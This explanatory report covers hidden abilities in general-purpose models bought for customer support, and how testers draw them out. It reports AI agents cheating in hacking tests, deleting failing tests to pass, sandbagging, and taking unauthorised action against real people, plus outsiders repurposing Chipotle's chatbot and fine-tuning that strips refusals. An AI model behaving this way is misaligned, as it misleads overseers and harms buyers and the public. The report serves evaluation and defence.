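# Finding and documenting what else a general-purpose AI model can do when it is bought for one job

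## What does a buyer get when a general-purpose model is bought for one job?

A general-purpose AI model is trained broadly enough to do many unrelated tasks. The same model can draft a letter, write software, translate a contract or explain a blood test. Companies often buy such a model for a single job, such as customer support, and tend to look only at the abilities that job needs. Anything else the model can do is called an off-label capability, a term from medicine. These other abilities matter to the buyer because the public can sometimes use them at the buyer's expense and under the buyer's name.

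### Chipotle and Amazon in 2026

In March 2026, people found that Pepper, a chat assistant that customers of the restaurant chain Chipotle use to place orders, would answer programming questions and write Python code. The fullest account is Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?*, from June. Pepper dates from 2020 and runs on Amelia, a conversation system from the software company IPSoft. After the first examples spread, the developer Maksim Soltan worked out how Pepper's chat exchanged messages with its servers. Another developer, Rob Dezendorf, took up the idea and connected Pepper to OpenCode, an open-source program for writing software with AI. Dezendorf called the result ChipotlAI Max and published instructions for doing the same with the support chatbots of other companies, including Home Depot and Expedia. Chipotle then changed its product to block the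 connection.

That later project is well documented because the code was public and Dezendorf discussed it in an interview with Gizmodo. The original discovery has weaker support. CX Foundation's *Chipotle's Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) traces it to a LinkedIn post by Nishant Hooda, chief executive of Docket. CX Foundation lists Docket among the companies that sell tools for testing support agents, so Hooda had a commercial interest in the story. Neither CX Foundation nor Gizmodo reports asking Pepper a coding question or quotes Chipotle. Their dates are also hard to reconcile. CX Foundation wrote on March 24 that Chipotle had already fixed the problem, but on June 5 *ChipotlAI-Max* (Downes, 2026) quoted the ChipotlAI Max project page, which described Pepper as "still live". Chipotle may have restricted the chat window in March and left the servers behind it open until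 June, but that is a guess. It is also unclear what the episode cost. CX Foundation thought Chipotle had risked significant sums in AI usage, while Yafit Lev-Aritz, a law professor whom Gizmodo interviewed, thought the effect on Chipotle's costs was not meaningful, but neither gave a figure.

The other case concerns Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. A post on X on March 6 showed Rufus answering a question about how to turn readings from touch sensors into digital data for a robot. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Rufus AI shopping assistant can be easily jailbroken* judged the formula in the answer correct. When the reporter tried Rufus directly, it explained the differences between two families of computer processor on the first attempt. It also began to answer whether the AI bubble would burst, but broke off partway, and the reporter's other attempts failed. One reader commented that a comparison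 of processors is a perfectly good question for a shopping assistant, which seems right. The headline's "easily" therefore overstates the remaining evidence, which is the partial answer about the AI bubble, the post on X, and one further example that Ian Jacobs, an industry analyst, gave to CX Foundation.

Tom's Hardware could not establish which model Rufus, the Amazon shopping assistant renamed Alexa for Shopping in May 2026, ran on. Amazon lists several models: Claude Sonnet from the AI company Anthropic, Amazon's own Nova, and a custom model with knowledge of its product catalogue.

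In December 2023, a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot agreed to sell a car for $1, according to CX Foundation. *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reported that the parcel company DPD's chatbot had sworn at a customer and mocked DPD in a poem.

### What is inside the product

A program for ordering burritos can write Python because of how companies put these products together. An invented example makes the parts easier to see.

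Suppose a retailer wants an assistant on its website to deal with questions about orders, deliveries and returns. Most of its users are customers, but anyone can open the chat window and type. Besides writing replies, the assistant can look up an order, search the retailer's help pages, and issue a refund below a small limit.

The model is the part that takes in text and produces text. Its developer trained it by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until it became good at continuing and answering almost any kind of text. All of its abilities are stored in those same weights, so a company can't buy only the customer-support portion.

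The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the product places before each conversation. The retailer's prompt gives the assistant a name and a tone, summarises the returns policy and lists topics to decline. The model processes these instructions as part of its input text, so they change what it is likely to write next but remove nothing from its weights.

A tool is a function in another program that the model can call. The model can't access the retailer's order database directly, so it writes a request in a fixed format with the tool's name and an order number. The software around the model, called the scaffold, carries out the request and returns the result as text. The scaffold also keeps track of the conversation and lets the model plan, read what a tool returned, and try again.

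For example, a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The scaffold sends the model the system prompt, a description of the three tools and the customer's message. The model writes a call to the order look-up, and the scaffold runs it and returns the date and price. The model then searches the help pages for the rule on damaged goods and writes a refund request. The scaffold checks the amount against the limit and pays the refund. Next, the same customer asks for a Python script that sorts a list. The scaffold sends the same instructions and tool descriptions to the same weights, with the new request at the end. The model is able to write the script, but whether it does depends on whether the instruction to stay on topic outweighs the request, and such instructions sometimes fail.

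A narrow product therefore usually contains the whole general model. A company could instead train a small model from scratch on its own support transcripts, and that model could do little else, but few buyers have the data or the patience when the alternative is so quick. Richpanel, an integrator that sells support agents to online shops and other businesses, says that it "turns a general-purpose model into an operational CX agent" (CX is customer experience). By Richpanel's account, the buyer pastes in a web address, and the software reads the site, drafts a tone of voice and a set of procedures, connects to the shop's systems and goes live, typically within 5 to 20 minutes. That is too little time to train a model, so the set-up only adds text and connections to one that already exists.

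OpenAI's *Richpanel helps companies automate 50% of support in 30 days*, from November 2026, identifies the models in one such service. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol equip the support agents with their tools and procedures, and GPT-6 Luna holds the conversations. Luna is therefore the first model to examine if the buyer wants to know what a customer could get out of the product. Astra and Sol affect customers indirectly, through the procedures they helped to write. A buyer who reads "GPT-6 Astra" in a sales presentation and looks up its test results may be studying a model that no customer talks to. Richpanel also has a second AI review every closed conversation, so whatever a customer types later passes through another model too.

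Developers sell these models partly on their breadth. OpenAI's *A model guide for the GPT-6 family* (2026) addresses startups that want to build prototypes, test software features, or run long tasks across code repositories and databases. Luna may be weaker than Astra at some of this work, but a buyer cannot assume that a model bought for a support job lacks the other skills.

The model can also change while the product looks the same. When OpenAI described the work of Gradient Labs, a London company whose agents handle support for banks, the company was moving its live traffic to two small models, GPT-5.4 mini and nano. The company's chief scientist praised their response time, which suits spoken conversation. A bank's customers might notice only faster replies, but what else the agent could do may have changed too.

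### Capability, tendency and reach

A latent capability is something the model can do that its ordinary behaviour in the deployment does not show. The retailer's assistant might answer ten thousand questions about parcels without writing any Python, and a manager who read all the transcripts would not learn whether it could. "Off-label" is the broader term because it also covers abilities in plain view. If the retailer paid for an English-language service and the assistant replies in fluent Portuguese to a customer who writes in Portuguese, that ability is off-label but not latent.

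What a model can do is separate from what it tends to do. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, but a model that refuses 99 in 100 requests for help breaking into a computer may still be quite capable of helping. Its refusals are evidence of how it tends to respond but little evidence of its skill, and it may help if the request is worded differently.

How much an extra ability matters also depends on the model's tools. The retailer's model may be able to write a database command that would delete every order on file, but with only a look-up tool, it can only display that command in the chat window. Gizmodo reports that Pepper wrote Python, but not that it ran any on Chipotle's machines. The same ability would have been a much more serious discovery if Pepper had had a tool for running code.

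The distinction matters to the buyer because better instructions may shift a tendency, and the integrator can remove a tool, but the capability remains as long as the model is in use. It matters again when someone rewrites the instructions or adds another tool.

### Three layers of ability

It helps to sort a model's abilities by what someone would have to do to bring them out. The first layer is what the product does as deployed, which is what the buyer paid for. For example, the retailer's assistant finds a late parcel and refunds the delivery charge. Ordinary logs record this layer.

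The second layer is what a user can get the product to do through the chat window alone. For example, a student could persuade the retailer's assistant to finish a programming exercise. Sometimes the user hardly needs to persuade it. A reporter for The Information's *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild* asked the website chatbot of Glean, which makes AI search software, how much vodka to buy for a party of about 20. The chatbot recommended two to three bottles, then responded to requests for medical and legal advice in case a guest got hurt.

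The third layer is what the model could do if someone changed its prompt, tools or training. With a new system prompt, a code editor and permission to run programs, the retailer's model might be able to search the retailer's website for security flaws. Customers can't make those changes from the chat window, but the integrator can make most of them in an afternoon, and so could an intruder with the integrator's password.

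ChipotlAI Max shows that the boundary between the second and third layers is weaker than it looks. Dezendorf did not need access to Chipotle's system prompt or the model's weights, and had none so far as Gizmodo reports. Dezendorf could supply a scaffold, OpenCode, from outside because Pepper's servers accepted messages from a program other than Chipotle's own. A buyer who wants to know how much of the third layer is open to outsiders should therefore ask whether the chat service accepts traffic from anything except the buyer's website or app.

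### Where "off-label" comes from

A regulator approves a drug for particular conditions, doses and groups of patients, and the manufacturer prints these on the label. Doctors in many countries may also prescribe the drug for something else, which is called off-label use. For example, some musicians take propranolol, a medicine for high blood pressure, for stage fright. A general-purpose AI model bought for one job is similar in that the buyer has evidence about one use of a product that has others.

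The comparison with drugs fails in how the other effects come about. A drug acts on the body in the same way whatever the patient took it for, so a trial for one condition tends to reveal side effects that nobody was looking for. A model's off-label abilities mostly stay hidden until somebody types a new request, so a year of trouble-free parcel enquiries is much weaker evidence about a support assistant than a year of trouble-free patients is about a pill. Off-label prescribing also goes through a doctor, whereas the person at the retailer's chat window both chooses the use and receives the result.

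### Who can see and change what

The retailer's assistant involves three parties: the developer that trained the model, the integrator that built the support product on it, and the retailer that bought the product and uses it. Contracts vary, but the three usually divide responsibilities as follows.

| Party | Can usually see | Can usually change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data; its own test results; how the model behaves without the product's instructions | The weights; the model's built-in refusals; how long each version stays on sale |
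| Integrator | The system prompt; the tool definitions; full conversations, including every tool call | The choice of model; the system prompt; the scaffold; sometimes the weights, through fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) |
| Buyer | Conversations and complaints; its own order and refund records | Help pages and policies; the refund limit; which of its systems the product may touch; whether staff approve replies |

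One organisation can hold more than one of these positions. Amazon built and runs Rufus and also developed Nova, but for Claude Sonnet it depends on Anthropic like any other customer. Chipotle was a buyer, with IPSoft as its integrator. Coverage of Pepper names Amelia but not the language model inside it, and a buyer can easily know as little about the underlying model as readers of that coverage do.

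The division also affects who answers for a failure. After someone got the chatbot on the clothing company Gap's website to discuss sex toys and Nazi Germany, the integrator, a startup called Sierra whose software powered the chatbot, apologized to Gap, The Information reported.

Buyers have some control. With Richpanel's product, for example, the buyer's support team writes the test cases that the AI agent must pass before launch, and the buyer decides for each channel whether the agent sends its replies itself or drafts them for a person to approve. Integrators also run their own tests. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, checks each new OpenAI model against transcripts of real support conversations. According to OpenAI, it looks at whether the model follows instructions, calls tools accurately and stays coherent through tasks such as a refund with several steps. These are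 sensible tests of the job, but a model could pass them all and also be an expert at finding security flaws without the integrator or the buyer learning of it.

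## How can a tester draw out abilities without changing the model?

Typing one vague question into the retailer's chat window reveals little about what the model can do. Elicitation is deliberate work to get a model's best performance on a task. A tester can do much of it without changing the model's weights, by changing the text the model receives, the number of tries it gets, or the software around it. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the usual techniques, from prompts that encourage planning to groups of model instances that criticise one another's work.

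Suppose the retailer wants to know whether the model in its support assistant can debug programs. The task is harmless, and the tester can easily check an answer by running the repaired program and seeing whether the output is right. The tester starts with a short Python program that should add up a shopping basket but charges for the last item twice.

### Better instructions

The easiest step is to state the task and the format of the answer. If the tester pastes in a faulty program and writes "what's wrong here?", the model may reply with a paragraph of sound advice, which an automatic checker that accepts only a program will count as a failure. The tester can instead explain what the program should do and ask for only the complete corrected program. This takes a few minutes and a few extra lines of text, and it removes failures that come from misreading the task or giving a good answer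 in the wrong format.

Simple measures like this can achieve a lot in practice. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), AI models built scaffolds to help weaker models, and the researchers sorted the techniques in the finished scaffolds into twelve kinds. One of the weaker models was GPT-5.4-mini, which Gradient Labs was moving some of its bank support to. The most common techniques were enforcing an answer format, sending each type of question to its own instructions, making the model reason in steps, and always taking its most probable next word. Voting among several answers and extra checking passes appeared in only a minority of scaffolds. How often the builders chose a technique is weak evidence of how much it helped, but the common techniques are a sensible starting point for a tester with a small budget.

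If a description of the task isn't enough, the tester can add worked examples, which is called few-shot prompting. In a test of program repair, the tester puts two or three faulty programs, each followed by its corrected version, in the prompt before the program to be repaired. Someone has to write these examples, and the model processes them again with every request, which adds to the cost. They help most when the expected answer is easier to show than to describe. They can also spoil the test if one of them contains the same fault as the program to be repaired.

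Step-by-step reasoning helps with a different failure. A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. If it has to answer at once, it can do little computation on a problem with several steps. If it first writes out the basket total after each line of the program, it can use those intermediate results to find the line that goes wrong. This makes the answer longer and slower.

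Many recent models reason in steps without being asked, so asking adds less than it used to. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) compared three successive models on 100 problems. A simple request to reason in steps raised their scores from 86% to 91%, from 88% to 93%, and from 97% to 99%. A more elaborate prompt with many constraints did better still on the two older models, but on the newest, GPT-5, it did no better than the question alone. A tester who reuses a prompt tuned for an older model may therefore underestimate what a new one can do.

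With current models, the tester can often raise a reasoning setting so that the model writes more before it answers. Higher settings generally improve results, especially in subjects such as advanced mathematics, but they cost more, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). This guidance, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments' testing bodies, advises testers to report the setting next to the score.

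No tester can be sure of having found the best wording. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved that finding the best text prompt for a given model and task is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. They also proved that if a model can't do a long task unaided, a prompt much shorter than the task will, with high probability, not enable it to. These results concern worst cases and idealised tasks, and a good prompt for debugging a shopping basket is probably easy to find. But they show why failing with twenty prompts is weak evidence that a model can't do something.

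### Many tries

Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a wrong repair on Monday and a correct one on Tuesday. Let p be the chance that one try succeeds. The chance that one try fails is 1 − p, and the chance that k independent tries all fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 2% chance of succeeding on each independent try, ten tries give about an 18% chance of at least one success, and a hundred tries give about 87%. Tries are independent when each begins in a new conversation that includes nothing from the earlier ones. A tester who makes only ten tries will miss this ability about four times in five.

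The formula applies to one task at a time, and it gives a misleading result if the tester puts in an average across tasks. Suppose a model never solves half of the tasks and solves the other half 4% of the time. Its average success rate is 2%, but a hundred tries at each task would solve only about 49% of the tasks, because more tries don't help with the first half.

The tester also has to estimate p from a limited number of tries. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) used a standard correction for this in *Large Language Monkeys*. They made N tries at each problem, counted the C correct ones, and calculated the share of all possible groups of k tries that would contain at least one correct try. With 2 correct answers in 100 tries, 19% of groups of ten would contain at least one.

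Brown and colleagues tested the method on real software faults from the code-sharing site GitHub. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of them in one try and 56% at least once in 250 tries. The cost rises in proportion to the number of tries, but using a cheaper model can offset this. Five tries per fault with the DeepSeek model cost $10.80 in total and solved 29.6%, while single tries with GPT-4o cost $39 and solved 24%. Both models are long out of date, but the comparison still matters because a buyer may assume that a cheaper model can do less when the public uses it.

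Those percentages count a fault as solved if any try solved it. They measure usable ability only when somebody can pick out the right answer. For programs this is often easy, because the user can run each repair to see whether it works. A customer who asks the retailer's assistant how much of a medicine to give a child has no such check. If 2 answers in 100 are right and the customer can't tell which, collecting all 100 and choosing one at random still gives a 2% chance of being right.

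A tester can choose among a model's answers without knowing which is correct, using methods such as taking the most common answer or asking another model to score each one. Brown and colleagues tried both on mathematics problems with the model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. As the number of tries rose from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the best selection method picked a correct answer for only 41.4% of problems, up from 40.5%. A majority vote removes occasional slips by a model that is usually right, but it can't pick out a correct answer that the model gives once in a hundred tries.

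A check that seems sound can still let wrong answers through. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied programs that passed a short set of tests but failed a more thorough one. Suppose 2% of the retailer's tries produce a correct repair, and another 2% produce a wrong repair that passes the tester's checks. Half of the accepted repairs will be wrong, however many times the tester tries. When Stroebl and colleagues penalized each wrong program that was accepted, the best number of tries was often below ten. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports a related problem in mathematics, where models reached the right final answer by faulty reasoning. More tries did not reduce this problem, and it was worse on harder questions.

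Checks can also reject correct answers. Brown and colleagues examined 122 problems from one programming set they used, and 35 had known correct solutions that failed the official tests. A tester who relies on such a check will understate what the model can do.

### Tools, scaffolds and second opinions

For debugging, the obvious tool to add is a Python interpreter, which runs code and returns the output or the error message. It prevents failures that occur when the model has to predict a result that a computer could calculate exactly. A search tool similarly prevents failures caused by missing facts. Most of the work is in preparation, because someone has to connect the tool, describe it correctly to the model, and run it in an environment where mistakes can do no harm.

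In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. It has also disclosed that, during a routine test of this kind, AI agents took sustained and unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The retailer's debugging test is much less dangerous, but the tester should still keep the model away from the internet and live order data. The tester should also prevent it from editing the tests that decide whether its repair works, since deleting a failing test is an easy way to pass.

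A tool becomes more useful when the scaffold allows several rounds of work. In the retailer's test, the model would propose a repair, run it on a sample basket, see that the total was still wrong and revise the program. This removes the common failure of submitting an answer without checking it. Several rounds also help with tasks too long for one reply, if the scaffold keeps notes of what the model has already done.

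Scaffolds can use a lot of text, so testers set a token budget, the amount a model may read and write on a task before the test stops it. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with 40 computer security puzzles. The model could run commands and Python programs, and it attempted each puzzle ten times with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, so the whole test could have used a billion tokens. If the budget is too small, the model may fail a task it could have finished.

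The most elaborate method on UK AISI's list has several instances of the model check each other. One instance repairs the program, a second looks for mistakes in a fresh conversation, and the first then revises its work. This takes at least three requests instead of one, so it costs more. The second instance can catch mistakes that the first missed, but copies of the same model have the same knowledge gaps and may agree on the same wrong answer. The method is probably not worth the money when the tester can check the program by simply running it.

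### How to work through the failures

METR (2024), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, published guidelines for deciding which of these methods to try and when to stop. The tester first divides the tasks into a development set for practice and a test set for the final score. The tester then gives the model reasonable tools and a scaffold, runs it on the development set, and reads the failed attempts to find out why each one failed.

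METR calls a failure spurious if it is easy to fix and gives little evidence about the model's underlying ability. Examples are a bug that cuts off the instructions, a tool that doesn't work, a wrongly formatted answer, and a refusal on ethical grounds. An attentive person with no expert knowledge can usually spot such a failure, and it tends to recur in the same form. A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea or loses track of something it read earlier. METR also describes trade-offs, where fixing a failure on one task would worsen performance on others. For example, a model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to hurry will cause mistakes on other tasks.

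The tester fixes the spurious failures, tries in good faith to fix the rest, and runs the development set again. The tester repeats this until all the major kinds of failure have been dealt with, or the five most important if new kinds keep appearing. The model attempts the test set only after that. Any real failures that remain count against it.

The final test needs separate tasks because a tester who adjusts a prompt fifty times will end up with one that suits the practice tasks, partly by luck. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls tuning on the final test data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests three separate groups: 2 to 5 tasks to explore by hand, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score. A much higher score in practice than in the final test suggests that the tester has fitted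 the set-up to the practice tasks.

METR is more permissive about the final run. If a failure there is spurious, the tester may fix the problem and run the task again, or even count the attempt as a success. That makes sense if the aim is to avoid missing a dangerous ability, but it lets the tester make judgement calls after seeing the results. METR acknowledges that wrongly calling failures spurious would overstate the model's abilities. Its safeguard is a written explanation of every failed run, which an outsider can check against the transcript.

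METR had not run a full evaluation this way when it published the guidelines, and called them "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It hoped a small, experienced team could complete the work within a month. Few retailers will put that much work into testing a support assistant, but reading the failures before trusting a score takes little effort.

UK AISI's protocol focuses more on the design of the experiment. The tester first records a baseline score from a simple set-up, to measure how much later work adds. A small pilot run helps the tester find broken tools before running thousands of attempts. The tester must also prevent data leakage, for example by keeping the answers to the final tasks out of the prompts and examples. Researchers at UK AISI report negative results as well as positive ones, mainly so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. This also helps readers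 judge how far to trust a score, since 80% from the first set-up is more trustworthy than 80% from the best of forty.

### A test of the retailer's assistant

The numbers in this example are invented. The tester collects 100 short Python programs with one fault each, and writes hidden tests that show whether a repair works. The tester uses four programs for exploration, 70 for practice and 26 for the final score. The integrator supplies a test copy of the assistant, with the same model but no access to customers' orders. The tester then changes one thing at a time.

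| Set-up | Correct repairs out of 70 | Why the others failed |
|---|---|---|
| Live assistant, plain question | 9 | 34 refusals as off-topic; 15 replies with advice but no program; 12 wrong repairs |
| Test copy without the retailer's system prompt | 27 | 30 replies with advice but no program; 13 wrong repairs |
| The same, with a clear answer format | 38 | 3 replies in the wrong format; 29 wrong repairs |
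| The same, with a higher reasoning setting | 47 | 23 wrong repairs |
| The same, with a Python interpreter and five rounds of correction | 60 | 2 correct repairs that the hidden tests rejected; 8 wrong repairs |

The tester fixes the two faulty tests, which brings the last score to 62, and finds no easy way to correct the eight wrong repairs. On the 26 final programs, the live assistant gets 3 right and the best set-up gets 22, or 85%. With so few programs, the best set-up's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 66% to 94%. The retailer can still conclude that the model can debug short programs, which the live score alone would not have shown.

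Customers can't remove the system prompt or add an interpreter to the chat window, but they can run a repair on their own computer, paste the error message back, and ask again. For this task, that gives them both an interpreter and a way to check the repair. If every program had the same 3 in 26 chance of success on each try, ten fresh attempts through the live assistant would give about a 71% chance of at least one working repair. The real figure would be lower if the assistant always refused to repair some programs.

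### When the model refuses

The retailer's system prompt caused the 34 refusals in the example. They disappeared when the tester removed it, and no other obstacle was left because nobody trains a model to refuse harmless debugging. But the model's developer has probably trained it to decline requests for help breaking into a website, and may also run a separate filter that blocks such conversations. The buyer can't remove either the training or the filter. If the model refuses all 26 requests, it scores zero, just as it would if it didn't know how to break into a website.

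Refusals affect scores even in professional tests. UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from October 2025, examined 6,390 attempts by nine models at hacking exercises. One model refused in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy filter in 30%. Several often gave up on difficult tasks, and about 30% of their messages amounted to a statement that the task couldn't be solved with the information provided. A model that gives up in this way hasn't refused, but it may still be able to do the task.

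A refusal may also be hard to recognise. In the test with 40 security puzzles, Dubois and colleagues saw unexpectedly low scores and searched the transcripts for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". They found a few refusals but missed others, because the models refused in many ways. They then had another model read whole transcripts and sort them into four groups: no refusal, a partial refusal followed by real progress, an indirect refusal in which the model avoided the task without saying so, and a persistent refusal with no attempt. This method counts refusals more accurately, but it can't show what the model would have achieved if it had tried.

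Developers can find out what a model is able to do by testing a "helpful-only" version, which they have not trained to refuse. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends that developers give outside evaluators at least this version, with any filters switched off. An ordinary buyer of a support assistant is unlikely to get it, and the developer has good reason not to share it widely.

When a model refuses a harmful task, the tester can give it a harmless one that needs a similar skill. For example, the tester could write a small practice website with a known security flaw and ask the model to find and repair it. If the model succeeds, it probably has some ability to attack websites, even if it refuses to do so. Failure wouldn't settle the question, because finding and repairing a flaw takes slightly different skills from exploiting one, and the model may avoid both tasks.

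The buyer should at least count refusals separately from failed attempts. Singapore's AI safety institute (Singapore AISI, 2026) similarly recommends measuring capability and safety separately. In tests of whether AI agents leak private data, an agent that can't carry out its task may look safe only because it never gets far enough to leak anything. The retailer can also ask the developer how a helpful-only version scored on hacking tasks, since the developer is most likely to have run that test.

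## What does fine-tuning reveal that prompting misses?

When every prompt fails, the model may lack the ability, or the tester may not have found the right prompt. Fine-tuning helps tell these cases apart because the tester supplies a small set of examples of good work instead of having to guess the right wording. Further training on these examples changes the model's weights to make similar answers more likely.

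In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a request with a good answer. The software calculates how probable that answer is under the current weights, then adjusts the weights slightly to make it more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts instead of being given answers, a checker scores them, and the software makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable. To fine-tune the retailer's model for debugging, a tester would need faulty programs and their repairs for the supervised method, but only the faulty programs and the hidden tests for reinforcement learning.

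Fine-tuning also helps when refusals block a test. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies in which a small amount of fine-tuning undid a model's training to refuse. A retailer should not use fine-tuning to remove a model's refusals to help break into websites, because if it worked, the retailer would have a model that gives that help.

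### Who can fine-tune a model

Anyone with a model's weights and suitable hardware can fine-tune it. If the weights can't be downloaded, the buyer or integrator can fine-tune the model only if its developer, or a cloud company that hosts it, offers fine-tuning as a service.

OpenAI is phasing out that option. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access to the self-serve platform on May 7, 2026. In July, OpenAI excluded customers that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and on January 6, 2027, it will stop accepting new training jobs from the remaining customers. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the base models they were built on.

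Other companies still offer fine-tuning for some models. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists several Nova models and Anthropic's older Claude 3 Haiku, and Google Cloud supports supervised fine-tuning for some Gemini models. Microsoft extended fine-tuning for gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini, but only for current customers (*Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, 2026). These services help the buyer only if they offer the model inside the buyer's product.

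### Models with abilities hidden on purpose

A method for finding hidden capabilities is hard to judge when nobody knows which capabilities are there. Greenblatt and colleagues solved this by hiding some themselves. They say that a model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to typical requests, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would bring out such answers. A reasonable prompt must not supply the capability. In a test of translating single French words, for example, the prompt may ask the model to imitate a professional translator but may not include a French–English dictionary.

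Researchers trained models from the DeepSeek and Mistral families, each with about 7 billion weights, to answer well when a password appeared in the prompt and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. For most tasks, the weaker model was Pythia-1B. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password and compared the result with the model's score with the password.

The four main tasks were writing programs, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in programs, and answering multiple-choice questions from the MMLU collection. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on one good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. In a talk about the work, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*, one of the researchers said that eight examples were enough to restore most of the performance in mathematics. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred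 examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information.

The quality of the examples mattered more than the quantity. Locked models trained on answers from the weaker Llama-7B surpassed it but often stayed far below their own hidden level, however many examples they received. A developer that fine-tunes a new model on answers from an older one may therefore underestimate the new model. Greenblatt and colleagues made this criticism of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used examples from an earlier Claude.

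Training on one subject often unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password. But training on a subject that had played no part in the locking was not very effective. Fine-tuning a model on a harmless substitute, such as the practice website with a security flaw, may therefore not bring out the ability the tester cares about.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where a tester can recognise good answers but has none to show the model. In one version, the model wrote 640 answers per round and trained on the best 64, for 50 rounds. This recovered most of the model's hidden ability to write programs and explain mistakes. It worked badly in mathematics when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which solves so few problems that the training had almost no correct answers to reinforce.

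These locks were probably easier to open than natural ones. The researchers had trained the models to be good at the hidden tasks shortly before locking them, and had made no special effort to make the locks hard to remove. They trained some very small models from scratch with the lock in place, and these needed two to four times as much data to unlock. The results show that fine-tuning can recover an ability that ordinary prompts don't reveal, but not how often it would succeed with a commercial model.

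### Does fine-tuning always beat prompting?

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning with prompting and with activation steering, in which the tester changes the model's internal activity while it runs. They tried these methods on ordinary password-locked models and on models with a harder lock, built using circuit-breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's internal activity when it would otherwise show the hidden ability.

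On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden ability in both kinds of model, while steering failed. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning worked against the circuit-broken model. Combining methods also seemed to help. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever possible. The programming result gives a buyer good reason to care, because a tester using only prompts would have concluded that the model couldn't write the programs.

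*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, November 2026) complicates the choice. The researchers ran their own tests on the two kinds of locked model, using versions of Mistral. They recorded which attention heads, the components that move information between parts of the text, tended to be active together when a model answered normally and when it underperformed. They then trained small adjustments to the heads whose connections had weakened most. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly, where guessing among four options would score about 25%. A "base" model has not yet been trained to follow instructions, and an "instruct" model has.

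| Method | Password-locked base | Password-locked instruct | Circuit-broken base | Circuit-broken instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester writes the start of the reply | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning a small added set of weights (LoRA) | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
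| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

On the password-locked models, a prompt with five examples did much better than ordinary fine-tuning. This may be partly because there was too little training data. Niyigaba and colleagues compared methods with as few as four and sixteen examples, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues had needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. The best method also varied between models. When the researchers instructed Qwen3-32B to underperform on MMLU, five worked examples restored its score to 73%, while full fine-tuning averaged 64%. With Mistral-24B under similar instructions, full fine-tuning reached 68%, but the worked examples left the score at 16%, lower than with no intervention.

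A tester who has access to both methods should therefore use them both and report the higher score. The attention-head method looks promising because its results varied less from run to run than those of full fine-tuning, but it requires access to the model's internals, which a buyer of a hosted service doesn't have.

These experiments are also relevant to sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, without openly refusing. A developer may instruct or train a model to sandbag, but researchers have also observed models doing it without explicit instructions in controlled settings. None of the experiments described here shows that commercial support assistants sandbag, and a low score usually has a more ordinary cause, such as a poor prompt. Still, the possibility of sandbagging is another reason not to treat a low score as proof that a model lacks an ability.

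### Did training uncover the ability or teach it?

A model that scores high after fine-tuning may have learned the ability from the training. Suppose the retailer's model can't repair programs in an obscure language until a tester trains it on 50,000 repairs. This shows that someone could build a repair tool from the model, which is true of many models. If ten examples had been enough, the model would be more likely to have had the ability already, and a customer might bring it out with the right prompt.

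Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can each either bring out an ability or create one, so the type of training doesn't show which has happened. They use the term "accessible support" for everything a model can practically produce with limited tries, search and training. Training brings out an ability when it makes behaviour inside this set more frequent, and creates one when it enlarges the set.

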